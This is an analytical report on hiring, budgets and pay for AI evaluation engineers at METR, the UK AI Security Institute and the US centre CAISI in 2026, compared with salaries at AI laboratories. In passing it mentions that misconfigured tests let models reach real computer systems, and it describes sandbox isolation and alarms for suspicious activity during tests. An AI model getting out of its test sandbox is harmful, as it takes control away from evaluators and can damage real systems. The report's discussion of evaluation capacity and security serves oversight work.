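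A skilled person then has to do the task, and the time they take, called the human baseline, determines where the task goes on the curve. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of the 26 long tasks that lack a baseline, and each attempt took 12 hours, that would be 936 hours of expert work, or about half a year for one full-time employee. At $150 an hour, the rate METR pays its platform engineering interns, it would cost about $140,000. The real cost would be higher because some people would give up or do the work badly. If an engineer later has to change the task, the old timings may no longer apply.

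An evaluator can save money by asking experts how long they think a task would take, but their estimates may be wrong in the same direction. If long jobs usually take twice as long as people expect, the estimates will understate the length of the longest tasks and therefore the time horizons of the best models.

METR's estimate of how fast AI is advancing, which governments and journalists use, also depends partly on which tasks engineers have managed to build. The time horizon of the best models had doubled every 165 days since 2023 under METR's old task set, and every 131 days under the new set and platform. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

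METR also has too little capacity to test every model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may publish a measurement long after a model's release or skip the model. This is direct evidence of safety work left undone, although METR does not attribute it to a shortage of engineers in particular. Computing costs, access to models and a lack of long tasks could all limit its capacity.

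### What the employers ask for

In 2026, METR advertised separate posts for running evaluations and maintaining the platform. The evaluation execution post is closer to research engineering. The person hired runs models on tasks, checks the results, writes them up for companies and regulators, and improves the software between evaluations. METR wants a strong engineer who works quickly and can find bugs by reading transcripts, while good research judgement is an advantage but not a requirement. The post is in Berkeley, with an advertised salary of $286,000 to $503,000.

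The infrastructure post that METR advertised in March is a more traditional cloud engineering job. It requires at least eight years of experience with cloud systems but no background in AI research. METR lists "familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" as an optional extra. The salary range was about $286,000 to $429,000. The engineer manages networks, containers and deployments, and also helps colleagues with logins and other IT problems. Companies that sell software online need nearly all of the same work, so METR can recruit from a much larger pool than the people who already work in AI safety, but it also has to compete with other companies for good cloud engineers.

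Misconfigured tests let models reach real computer systems in 2026. An evaluation organisation therefore needs someone with security expertise to check the isolation before a test starts, as well as an engineer to write the test. METR has advertised a post for this kind of expertise, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, with a salary of $328,000 to $579,000. The top of that range is higher than for either of METR's other two posts.

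In July 2026 the AI Security Institute was also recruiting a security engineer to build what it calls "paved roads", standard ways of setting up a test that are secure unless somebody deliberately changes them. To prevent the network problem, for example, the engineer could provide a template for a test with two computers and no internet access. Researchers would then not need to write their own file, in which they might forget to block internet access. The engineer would also review new evaluation systems, look for ways an attacker could get into them, and build alarms for suspicious activity during tests. The institute preferred a good software engineer who thinks like an attacker and wants to learn the rest, and it did not require a career in security.

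AISI has also helped METR, the American centre and Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, adopt its sandboxes, so each can spend less time building sandboxes and more on the tests that run inside them. Sharing software reduces duplicated work and, in that sense, the demand for engineers. But a serious flaw in Inspect could affect several evaluators at once, which makes the few people who maintain it more important.

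The Frontier Assessment team at the American centre does the work most like METR's. In a 2026 notice, CAISI sought a member of technical staff to build and maintain evaluation software, run the tests, follow the state of AI and brief officials. The centre, now called CAISSI, says the team builds infrastructure for large evaluations that need quick results and works on measuring partial progress in difficult tasks. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack gets zero, the same as one that fails at the first. To tell them apart, an engineer has to build checkpoints into the task without giving the model hints.

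Some evaluation jobs need much less engineering. CAISI also advertised for cyber specialists who would compare its tests with the methods of real attackers and explain the results to national security officials. Applicants needed a current top-level security clearance and experience in areas such as finding software flaws.

Neither government institute was hiring many engineers by the autumn. CAISSI's careers page listed every team as not hiring on 30 September 2026. UK AISI's *Careers* listed no open technical roles in November, only a Workplace Technology Engineer for the institute's internal systems. The institutes may have been between hiring rounds, but the work their summer advertisements described was not finished.

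### Outside evaluators and audits

New arrangements for outside checks may add to demand. In September 2026, around the time its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. An audit law in Illinois could also create work for third-party evaluators.

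METR claims to have carried out the first embedded red-teaming and the first evaluations of models that companies were using internally. By August 2026 it had also spent three months on an industry-wide risk assessment programme, collecting information from companies and running its own tests. It expected to do much more of this work.

A laboratory's unreleased models may run on internal software that does not work with Inspect, so an embedded evaluator needs engineers to connect the two. They may have to do the same at the next laboratory, with different software and security rules. The evaluator also needs them to build a way to keep one company's secrets from another. If it relies on the laboratory's engineers to run the tests, it needs its own engineers to check that they did so properly, or its conclusions will not be independent.

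Regulation would also require evaluations to be more reliable. METR acknowledged in August that it did not yet run evaluations consistently at the scale, speed and reliability needed for formal roles in regulation. A research group can publish a result late or explain that some runs failed. But if a company could release a model only after an auditor had found it below some threshold, the decision in the 9,000-run example might depend on whether the auditor left out the 180 failed runs or counted them as failures. The company would have good reason to dispute that choice. The auditor would need to set rules for failed runs before the test began and have engineers on call to keep the test running.

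Nobody yet knows how many jobs this will create. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own published rules might need mostly lawyers and people who can read technical documents. An audit that repeats the company's tests would need most of the infrastructure that METR and AISI have built. Demand also depends on how many evaluators are embedded, who pays them, how much access they get and how long they stay. A team of five engineers at each of the three leading laboratories would make only 15 posts. Evaluation organisations might struggle to fill even these quickly, because the people best prepared for the work already run evaluations at METR, the government institutes or the laboratories.

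## How the British and American institutes recruit engineers

Government institutes want the same engineers as the laboratories and METR, but must hire under rules that companies don't face. Even an institute with plenty of work for engineers can't hire them without funding and the legal authority to appoint the people it wants. In 2026 the British institute, AISI, had far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI, and could hire engineers from almost any country. CAISI had a quick legal route for appointing engineers, but its budget had not grown for three years.

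### What AISI can spend

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute said its funding was £66 million per financial year. A New York Times report that The Indian Express republished in May gives £360 million. That is about five and a half times the annual amount, so it presumably covers several years.

Engineers' salaries take up only a small part of AISI's annual budget. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, the most AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget. AISI also has to pay for pensions, computing, research grants and its policy and operations staff, but it could probably have afforded more engineers by spending less on something else.

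On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is to test new AI systems, conduct research and develop technical standards. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that governments were under pressure after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during tests.

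The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, although it did for some other items in the same package, such as the AI Economics Institute's £23 million over three years. If AISI's money also covers three years, it adds £40 million a year and raises the budget by about 60%. Over five years it would add £24 million a year, or 36%. The Treasury also did not say how many people AISI would hire. If the institute spent a quarter of the £40 million on engineers who cost £150,000 each, including pensions and taxes, it could employ about 66 more. It could also spend most of the money on computing and hire very few.

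The same package funds other organisations that will probably want similar people, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and a £70 million centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems. AISI may therefore have to compete for engineers with other parts of the government as well as with companies.

### How many people work there

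Published counts of AISI's staff conflict:

| Date | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI Security Institute, home page | Over 100 technical staff |
| May 2026 | New York Times report in The Indian Express | Roughly 100 employees in total |
| June 2026 | AI Security Institute, "About" page | 100+ technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams |

If AISI had more than 100 technical staff as well as several other teams, its total must have been noticeably higher than 100. The newspaper may have counted only the technical staff, who include scientists as well as engineers. The institute's own figure of "over 100" could mean 105 or 180, so AISI, which claimed in March to be growing quickly, could have grown a lot by June without changing the description.

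The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was AISI's parent department until July 2026, but DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) only repeats that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. The detailed tables cover the whole department and do not show AISI separately. DSIT grew from 2,319 staff to 3,895 in the year to the end of March 2026, but it absorbed another agency during that year, so the increase can't be used to estimate the institute's growth.

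The department reports that 12.8% of its core staff left during the year for other employers or other parts of government, and 6.3% left the civil service altogether. If AISI lost technical staff at the 12.8% rate, it would need to hire about 13 people a year to stay at 100. Its real rate may be much higher, because some of its staff told The New York Times that they had come for a government "tour of duty". If the average stay were two years, AISI would have to hire about 50 people a year to keep the same headcount.

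Engineers who leave may also need permission for their next job. Civil service rules limit how former officials and their new employers can use inside knowledge. These limits last up to one year for most staff and two years for the most senior. Someone who had spent a year looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's models might have to apply before joining OpenAI. The rules don't seem to block many moves. DSIT approved all 33 applications it received in 2025–26, 12 of them with conditions. The figures do not include people who decided against joining because they disliked the rules.

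### Who AISI can hire

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, with exceptions that the Civil Service Commission defines. Within those rules, the AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire engineers of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But applicants for non-technical posts need Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or some other qualifying link to the UK. Xander Davies, the American who leads AISI's red team, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

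Security vetting further narrows the pool of candidates. Beyond the basic checks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Some posts need SC clearance, which gives regular access to secret material. The careers page also gives two years as the usual minimum for SC clearance, but in a July 2026 advertisement for a security engineer, AISI told applicants they should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Developed vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten years' residence.

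Suppose a Brazilian engineer moved to London a year ago to work for a bank. AISI could sponsor her visa and hire her to build evaluations, but it normally couldn't give her the security engineer's job for another four years. If her tests found that a model could help someone attack a power station, she might also be unable to attend the meeting where officials discussed how to respond.

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that slow and restrictive clearance can prevent experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. He also criticises rigid promotion structures, standard interview panels and name-blind recruitment, in which assessors don't see who the applicant is. Name-blind recruitment is meant to prevent bias, but the best evidence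 of an engineer's ability may be a well-known program published under her own name. AISI asks applicants for some technical posts to show public work, so assessors presumably learn who those applicants are.

Wallich thinks AISI has still attracted strong technical people, partly because the government has given it more freedom to recruit specialists. One example is a pilot of "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the usual standards for interviews and oversight. Judging by the name, officials approve a whole category of posts at once, so managers don't have to make a case for each one. AISI also takes people on through secondments and consulting contracts, so its vacancies don't cover everyone who does the work.

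### The move to the Prime Minister's office

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* places the institute in the Cabinet Office, while Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) places it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. These are compatible because the new office contains 10 Downing Street and the main parts of the Cabinet Office.

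People who knew the institute worried that the move would delay its work and drive staff away. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, argued that any reorganisation of this kind takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of leading AI models. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that he asked ministers to make sure AISI kept its momentum. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations.

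A transfer can delay hiring because an institute may need new people to approve its posts, a new payroll and a new office to run security checks. But the move did not stop AISI's recruitment immediately. Its advertisement for the Misuse Red Team had a deadline of 30 September, more than two months after Burnham announced the change. In late November, the careers page still described AISI as part of DSIT, probably only because nobody had updated the text.

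The move has brought AISI closer to the prime minister and given it more to do. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December 2026, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation of their models. He also asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Policy staff can do some of this work, but evaluating more models for more governments also needs engineers and computing power.

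AISI's leadership began changing before the transfer. Its director, Oliver Ilott, became an interim director general at DSIT in August 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replaced him. Beaumont was still interim director in June 2026.

Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist in June, but by 23 November the careers page listed him as the former chief scientist. It also listed Yarin Gal as a former research director, a job he must have left by June, when Chris Summerfield held it. The page still showed Irving and Gal recommending AISI as a place to work. An engineer who applied because of the research Irving led would want to know who now decides what the institute studies.

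### One engineering vacancy in November

On 23 November, AISI's only engineering vacancy was for a Workplace Technology Engineer on a team in Business Operations, and AISI did not count it as a technical role. The job does not involve testing models or building evaluations, so it does not show demand for research engineers.

AISI may still have been hiring despite the lack of other vacancies. It had advertised technical posts with deadlines in June, July and September, and its selection process is long enough that some September applicants could still have been waiting for an answer. The government had also announced the extra £120 million less than a month earlier. Before advertising posts with that money, AISI would have to learn how much it could spend each year, decide which teams should grow and get the posts approved. If the money is meant for people, new advertisements should appear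 in 2027. If none do, either the money has been spent on other things or something else is delaying recruitment.

### How CAISSI's direct-hire authority works

US federal agencies usually have to score and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets them skip these steps. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, used this authority in 2026 to recruit a member of technical staff for its Frontier Assessment team.

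Applicants had to send a résumé of no more than two pages. Under direct hire, staff checked it against the minimum requirements and passed everyone who met them to the hiring manager. If 200 people applied and 60 qualified, the manager could consider all 60 and choose the one who had already built an evaluation platform. Under the usual procedure, the manager might see only the highest-ranked group, and a veteran could come ahead of an engineer with more relevant experience. The only remaining priority under direct hire was for well-qualified federal employees who had lost their jobs or were about to.

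CAISI also reserved the right to select more than one applicant from the notice and to share applications with other managers at NIST.

The notice refers to occupations for which NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates". This phrase is mainly a legal formula, so it is not strong evidence that AI safety engineers are scarce. US law allows direct hiring when candidates are in severely short supply or the government has a critical need for them, and an agency relying on the first ground has to say so. The phrase also applies to whole occupations, and the notice places the job in series 2210, a federal category for information technology work in general, which includes people who run networks and help desks. NIST may well have found it hard to recruit engineers who understand advanced AI, but the phrase would appear in the notice even if this job had attracted hundreds of good applicants.

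Direct hire speeds up selection but doesn't make more people eligible. CAISI employs only US citizens, which excludes permanent residents and foreign engineers working in the United States on visas. The British institute, by contrast, can put an American in charge of its red team. CAISI staff also have to work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. Candidates for the 2026 post had to pass a drug test and disclose their financial interests, and the disclosure might be awkward for someone with shares in a laboratory the centre tests.

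The job was also less secure than an ordinary federal post. CAISI could extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition. It could also require a one-year trial period, after which the job would end automatically unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person advanced the public interest. An engineer who had done good work could therefore lose the job because nobody had completed the certificate, or because priorities had changed, since the agency could consider its own needs as well as the engineer's performance.

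A four-year term is long enough for useful work and may suit an engineer who plans to return to a company, but the centre loses that person's knowledge when the term ends. If it had 40 engineers and each stayed the full four years, it would have to hire ten a year on average just to stay the same size.

### From open recruitment to no vacancies

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published on 19 December 2025, invited software engineers, research engineers and other experts to register for jobs or other arrangements with the American centre over the following months. Some could join as federal employees, while others could come as guest researchers or work with the centre through a non-profit organisation. CAISI's careers page went up on 3 February 2026. During the year, the centre issued job notices for Frontier Assessment, for engineers and scientists in Agent Security, and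 for cyber specialists.

The need for these engineers came partly from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which gave the centre 17 tasks, including research on security, evaluations related to national security and studies of foreign AI systems. The centre did not get a larger budget for this work. If it had divided its $10 million annual budget equally, each task would have received about $590,000, enough for perhaps two engineers and some computing.

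By 30 September 2026 all six of the centre's teams were listed as not hiring: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. The only opening left was through a National Academies research fellowship programme, which accepts applications for Applied Systems in February and August.

The date shows only when NIST last updated the page. That was the day after Trump's order to stop writing "artificial intelligence", so the update may have changed only the vocabulary, and some teams could have stopped hiring months earlier. It was also the last day of the federal financial year, when an agency may not yet know its budget for the next one.

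CAISI gave no reason for the lack of vacancies. It may have filled its posts earlier in the year and run out of money for more, in which case the recruitment round succeeded. It may also have stopped hiring because its leadership changed, or because the White House was deciding what to do with it. The number of engineers it appointed in 2026 would help to settle the question, but it does not publish that number on its careers page.

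### Three directors in four months

The centre's leadership became unstable soon after the recruitment round began. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall, an energy official from Trump's first term, took over about a week after that report and resigned three months later. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office only since 30 June, then also became the centre's acting director.

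The Commerce Department played down Fall's resignation. In Axios' *Scoop*, an official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article also reports that the centre has lost staff, but not how many or when.

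The way Burns lost the job may have affected recruitment more than the vacancy itself. Few people know how to test an advanced model, and many of them learned at a laboratory. An engineer at Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether the government would hold her employer against her too. There is no evidence that the centre has rejected an engineer for this reason, and the White House may apply a stricter standard to directors. Still, an engineer with a good job might not take the risk. The British institute, by contrast, advertises that its leaders have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

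Candidates also had reason to wonder who would run the centre. On 12 October CNA relayed a report in The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI still formally reported to the director of NIST.

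Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could suppress or soften findings that AI companies dislike. Its defenders think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A larger budget would pay for more engineers, but some of the best candidates might stay away if they expected nobody outside the government to see their results. By August, members of Congress were already asking why the centre had stopped publishing its research.

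### Money from Congress

Kratsios discussed the centre's recruitment at a House hearing in July 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he said it was difficult to get people to work in government, and harder still to get experts in testing and evaluation, who can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty", which he said would require resources.

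His testimony is better evidence of a hiring problem than the phrase in the job notice, because he described the specific people the centre needs. He also wanted to give more money to the body that tests AI, even though his administration takes a hands-off approach to the technology. However, if the report about his role is correct, he had been helping to run the centre since the spring, so he was also making the case for his own organisation. He did not say how many engineers the centre lacked.

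The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. If each member of staff costs $250,000 a year, including benefits, the whole $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. Direct-hire authority might help the centre fill a post in weeks, but no change to the hiring rules could raise that limit.

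A pending bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year, enough for 80 people on the same assumption. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Congress usually has to vote the money separately, so passing the bill would not guarantee the funding. A legal basis might still help with recruitment, because an engineer who accepts a four-year post now can't be sure the centre will last that long. The funding alone would not open the posts to foreigners or remove the trial period.

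The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, which would be more than AISI's £66 million. He proposed that amount in a committee amendment, but FedScoop reports that he withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

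## How government pay compares with laboratory pay

Even with $100 million a year, the American centre could not match OpenAI's salaries, because the federal pay scale it uses stops at $197,200. In October 2026 OpenAI was offering at least $380,000 for one of its safety posts. The British institute's published scale stops at £145,000, while Anthropic's London range for alignment engineers starts at about £260,000. If "industry-level" pay means what OpenAI and Anthropic offer, neither institute pays it. The description is more accurate if the comparison is with Google DeepMind, whose published American range overlaps with the federal one.

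### How AISI makes up a salary

A technical salary at the AI Security Institute (AISI) consists of a base salary and a technical allowance. The amounts below come from AISI's advertisement for the Misuse Red Team, which closed on 30 September 2026. The last column shows the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of the base salary and is not included in the total.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Pension contribution |
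|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

At Level 7, the base of £74,605 and the allowance of £70,395 total £145,000. The pension contribution of about £21,613 brings the package to about £166,613. AISI says that "most" offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, so a few may fall outside that range.

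The allowance lets AISI pay far more than the base scale would, and about doubles the pay of a Level 7 engineer. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so an engineer promoted from one to the other gets the whole rise as allowance, as does one whose pay rises within a level. AISI says the job is outside the civil service's pay framework for digital, data and technology staff because it requires deep expertise in advanced AI.

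AISI doesn't explain why the allowance earns no pension. If the allowance were pensionable, the contribution for a Level 7 engineer would be about £42,000, nearly twice the actual amount. Cost is probably not the whole reason, because contributions on a £50,000 allowance for each of 100 staff would add about £1.4 million a year, or roughly 2% of AISI's budget. A likelier reason is that the government sees the allowance as a response to the current job market. If competition for engineers weakened, it could offer new recruits a smaller allowance, but it would still owe the pensions that earlier recruits had built up.

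### How NIST's pay bands work

The American centre's engineers are on NIST's own pay system. Most federal employees are on a scale with 15 grades, but NIST uses career paths and five broad bands. NIST's *Before You Apply* explains that the ZP path covers science and engineering, and that higher bands mean more responsibility and expertise. ZP band IV roughly matches federal grades 13 and 14, and band V matches grade 15.

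NIST then adjusts pay for the local job market. In 2026 it added 33.94% to the national rate in Washington and 46.34% in San Francisco. The lowest national rate in band IV works out at about $90,925, which gives these local minimums in dollars:

$$\text{Washington: } 90{,}925 \times 1.3394 \approx 121{,}785$$

$$\text{San Francisco: } 90{,}925 \times 1.4634 \approx 133{,}060$$

In February 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, advertised a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 for engineers and scientists on its Agent Security team. These figures appear in a job board's copy of NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026). They match official documents, since CAISI's own notice places the job in ZP bands IV and V, and the Washington pay chart from NIST (2026) lists $121,785 as the bottom of band IV and $197,200 as the top of band V.

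The job board also described the post as grade 12, with a base salary of $74,441 to $96,770. This is almost certainly a mistake, because CAISI wanted applicants with a year's experience at the level of grade 12, but the job itself starts at the equivalent of grade 13. An engineer who read only that line would have thought the job paid far less than it did.

The $197,200 maximum is a general limit on federal pay. Ordinary federal salaries cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior officials, according to *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) from OPM, the government's personnel office. The limit has the most effect in San Francisco, where the local adjustment is larger. The San Francisco chart from NIST (2026) gives $133,060 to $197,200 for band IV and $184,950 to $197,200 for band V. An engineer who starts at the bottom of band V there can get raises of only $12,250,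 or about 7%, until the government lifts the limit, compared with $27,921 in Washington.

NIST considers its staff for raises and performance bonuses, but an outstanding engineer in San Francisco could start at the salary limit or reach it within a few years.

The pay scale also rises slowly. In December 2025 the centre advertised for a research scientist in the same two bands at $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The February range was 1% higher, in line with that year's general federal pay rise.

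### What the laboratories advertise

Anthropic's pay range rose much faster over the same few months. In January 2026 the company was offering $315,000 to $340,000 for an alignment engineer or scientist in San Francisco. A copy of the advertisement posted on 6 March gives a range of $350,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic's application page lists the same figures. The minimum had risen by 11% and the maximum by 47%, for a job with the same six sample projects. Not everyone on the team necessarily got a large raise, since Anthropic may have wanted to attract more senior people through the same advertisement, or may already have been paying some of the team more than the old maximum.

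Anthropic's pay range for the London version of the job also widened, from £250,000–£270,000 in January to £260,000–£370,000 by June. The June range is less certain because it comes from a job board's copy of Anthropic's advertisement.

OpenAI has raised its minimum advertised pay for safety roles more than its maximum. In 2023 it offered research engineers and research scientists on the Superalignment team the same $245,000 to $450,000 range, according to the Chat GPT Is Eating the World blog post *OpenAI is hiring for new Superalignment team*. In January 2026 OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) gave an estimated base salary of $310,000 to $460,000. The title is "researcher", but OpenAI says it wants "exceptional research engineers" to build tests of dangerous capabilities.

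By October, OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, to work on the risks of AI that improves itself. The minimum is 55% higher than Superalignment's in 2023, but the maximum is only 11% higher. These are three different jobs, so the figures do not show how pay for the same work changed, but they do suggest that OpenAI now pays its lowest-paid safety hires much more.

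Google DeepMind advertises much lower base pay. Its August listing, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), gives a US range of $174,000 to $253,000. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists almost the same range, with a maximum of $252,000. Both listings are copies on outside sites, but a serious error is unlikely because they nearly match.

DeepMind may appear to pay less than Anthropic partly because Google sets its ranges by role, level and location, while Anthropic's single range of $350,000 to $500,000 probably covers several levels of seniority. For a more senior research engineer, in a post not specific to safety, Google DeepMind has advertised $262,000 to $365,000, which starts just above the top of the safety range. Even so, the top of this senior range is only slightly above Anthropic's minimum.

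### Comparing jobs in the same city

Exchange rates and living costs make it misleading to compare a London salary with one in San Francisco, so the table groups the posts by city. It also excludes equity and bonuses.

| City | Post | Date (2026) | Base pay or salary | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | CAISI, band IV | February | $133,060–$197,200 | Official pay chart |
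| San Francisco | CAISI, band V | February | $184,950–$197,200 | Official pay chart |
| San Francisco | Google DeepMind, AGI safety engineer | August | $174,000–$253,000 | Job boards |
| San Francisco | OpenAI, Preparedness researcher | January | $310,000–$460,000 | Job board |
| San Francisco | Anthropic, alignment engineer / scientist | March | $350,000–$500,000 | Employer |
| San Francisco | OpenAI, self-improvement safety researcher | October | $380,000–$500,000 | Employer |
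| London | AISI, Level 4 | September | £85,000–£95,000 | Employer |
| London | AISI, Level 7 | September | £145,000 | Employer |
| London | Anthropic, alignment engineer / scientist | June | £260,000–£370,000 | Job board |

OpenAI's self-improvement job is also open to people in London, but OpenAI gives the salary range only in dollars and notes that pay may depend on the local market. Converting the range into pounds would therefore give only a guess at London pay. Google DeepMind advertised its safety engineering job in London in July without publishing a salary.

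Matching the jobs by seniority is harder than matching them by city. CAISI asks for one year of specialised experience for band IV and a year of more advanced experience for band V. DeepMind asks its London applicants for three years in software or machine learning. Anthropic asks for "significant" experience but doesn't say how many years. A reasonable basis for comparison is an engineer with several years of experience who is not yet leading a team.

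For that engineer in San Francisco, the midpoint of CAISI's band IV is about $165,000, compared with about $214,000 for DeepMind's range and $425,000 for Anthropic's. Few offers will match these midpoints exactly, but moving from CAISI to DeepMind might bring a 30% raise, and moving to Anthropic could more than double the engineer's salary. A band V engineer on $190,000 might even take a small cut in base pay to join DeepMind at the bottom of its range.

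In June, AISI expected to hire most people for its Model Transparency team in London at Level 4. Anthropic's minimum salary is about three times what Level 4 pays. Even an engineer at Level 7 would earn £115,000 less than that minimum, or about £93,000 less after counting AISI's pension contribution. Income tax and national insurance in England take 47p of each extra pound at this level, so the £115,000 gap shrinks to about £61,000 a year in take-home pay, before either engineer pays into a pension.

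However, few AISI engineers could get the Anthropic job. In January Anthropic said it was hiring for alignment in London only "opportunistically" and giving priority to San Francisco. It warned London applicants that they might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit. A typical AISI applicant's alternative may be a bank or an ordinary technology company, where the pay gap may be much smaller. The few who could get the Anthropic job give up the full difference in pay by working at AISI, and they are probably the engineers AISI most wants.

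An engineer senior enough to design a whole evaluation programme usually gives up more money by working for the government than a junior colleague does. AISI's Level 7 salary is £50,000 above the top of Level 4, while the top of Anthropic's London range is £110,000 above the bottom. In San Francisco, the most experienced federal engineer earns at most $12,250 more than the lowest salary in band V.

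### Equity

All three laboratories offer equity as well as salary. Equity is a stake in the company, usually shares that an employee receives over several years. None of these advertisements lists the amount of equity, so any figure for total pay is a guess.

If a laboratory promises an engineer shares worth $400,000 today, spread evenly over four years, they add $100,000 a year at today's price. That rises to $200,000 a year if the company's value doubles soon after the engineer joins, and falls to $50,000 if it halves. An engineer may also have to wait for a chance to sell shares that do not trade on a stock exchange. DeepMind's engineers can receive publicly traded shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet describes these grants as discretionary and subject to approval by its board or the board's delegate, so applicants can't count on them as they can on salary.

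The institutes offer nothing similar to equity. The closest equivalent is AISI's pension, which is more predictable but has no chance of a sudden large gain. Engineers who leave a laboratory usually lose the shares they have not yet received, so moving to AISI can cost them more than the difference in salary. But an engineer whose shares have already made a lot of money may find a government salary easy to accept.

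### Other public-interest employers

AISI's pay looks generous next to that of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Turing's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026), an April advertisement for a permanent post in London, offered £45,505 to £51,241 for building prototypes and running experiments on how AI systems behave under attack. Experience of machine learning or cybersecurity was useful but not essential, so the fairest comparison is probably with AISI's lowest level. The minimum there, £65,000, is still 27% above the Turing's maximum.

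Without the allowance, AISI would pay its less senior engineers about what the Turing does. AISI's base salary at Level 3 is £39,850, less than the Turing's minimum, and its Level 4 base is within the Turing's range. The Turing also required applicants to be eligible for developed vetting, which most AISI posts do not need.

Whether AISI's pay puts off good engineers depends a great deal on where they work now. An engineer who moves from the top of the Turing's range to the bottom of AISI's Level 4 gets a 66% raise, while an Anthropic engineer who accepted the same salary would take a cut of about two-thirds.

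In the United States, by contrast, the government pays less than other public-interest employers. METR's August 2026 salary range for running evaluations, work much like that of the centre's Frontier Assessment team, starts at $286,000, nearly $89,000 above the federal maximum. METR is a non-profit that tests models for the public benefit, so engineers who don't want to work for an AI company have an alternative to the government. To recruit them, the centre has to offer something METR can't, such as work with the national security agencies.

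### Why some engineers accept less

AISI presents its main attractions as early access to unreleased models from several companies, plenty of computing power, and freedom to pursue research without pressure to improve a product. It also emphasises its influence, since its staff share their findings with the companies and with senior officials. Some staff can work from offices outside London, including in Darlington and Cardiff, where a salary of £90,000 buys considerably more.

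Some of these attractions have limits. AISI's researchers can compare models from competing laboratories to see whether they share a weakness, but they usually don't know how the companies trained them. A safety engineer at Anthropic may know how the company trained its models, but sees only Anthropic's unreleased ones. The same trade-off applies in the United States, where CAISI tests models before release only because companies agree to it. An engineer who joins for the access is relying on companies to keep cooperating.

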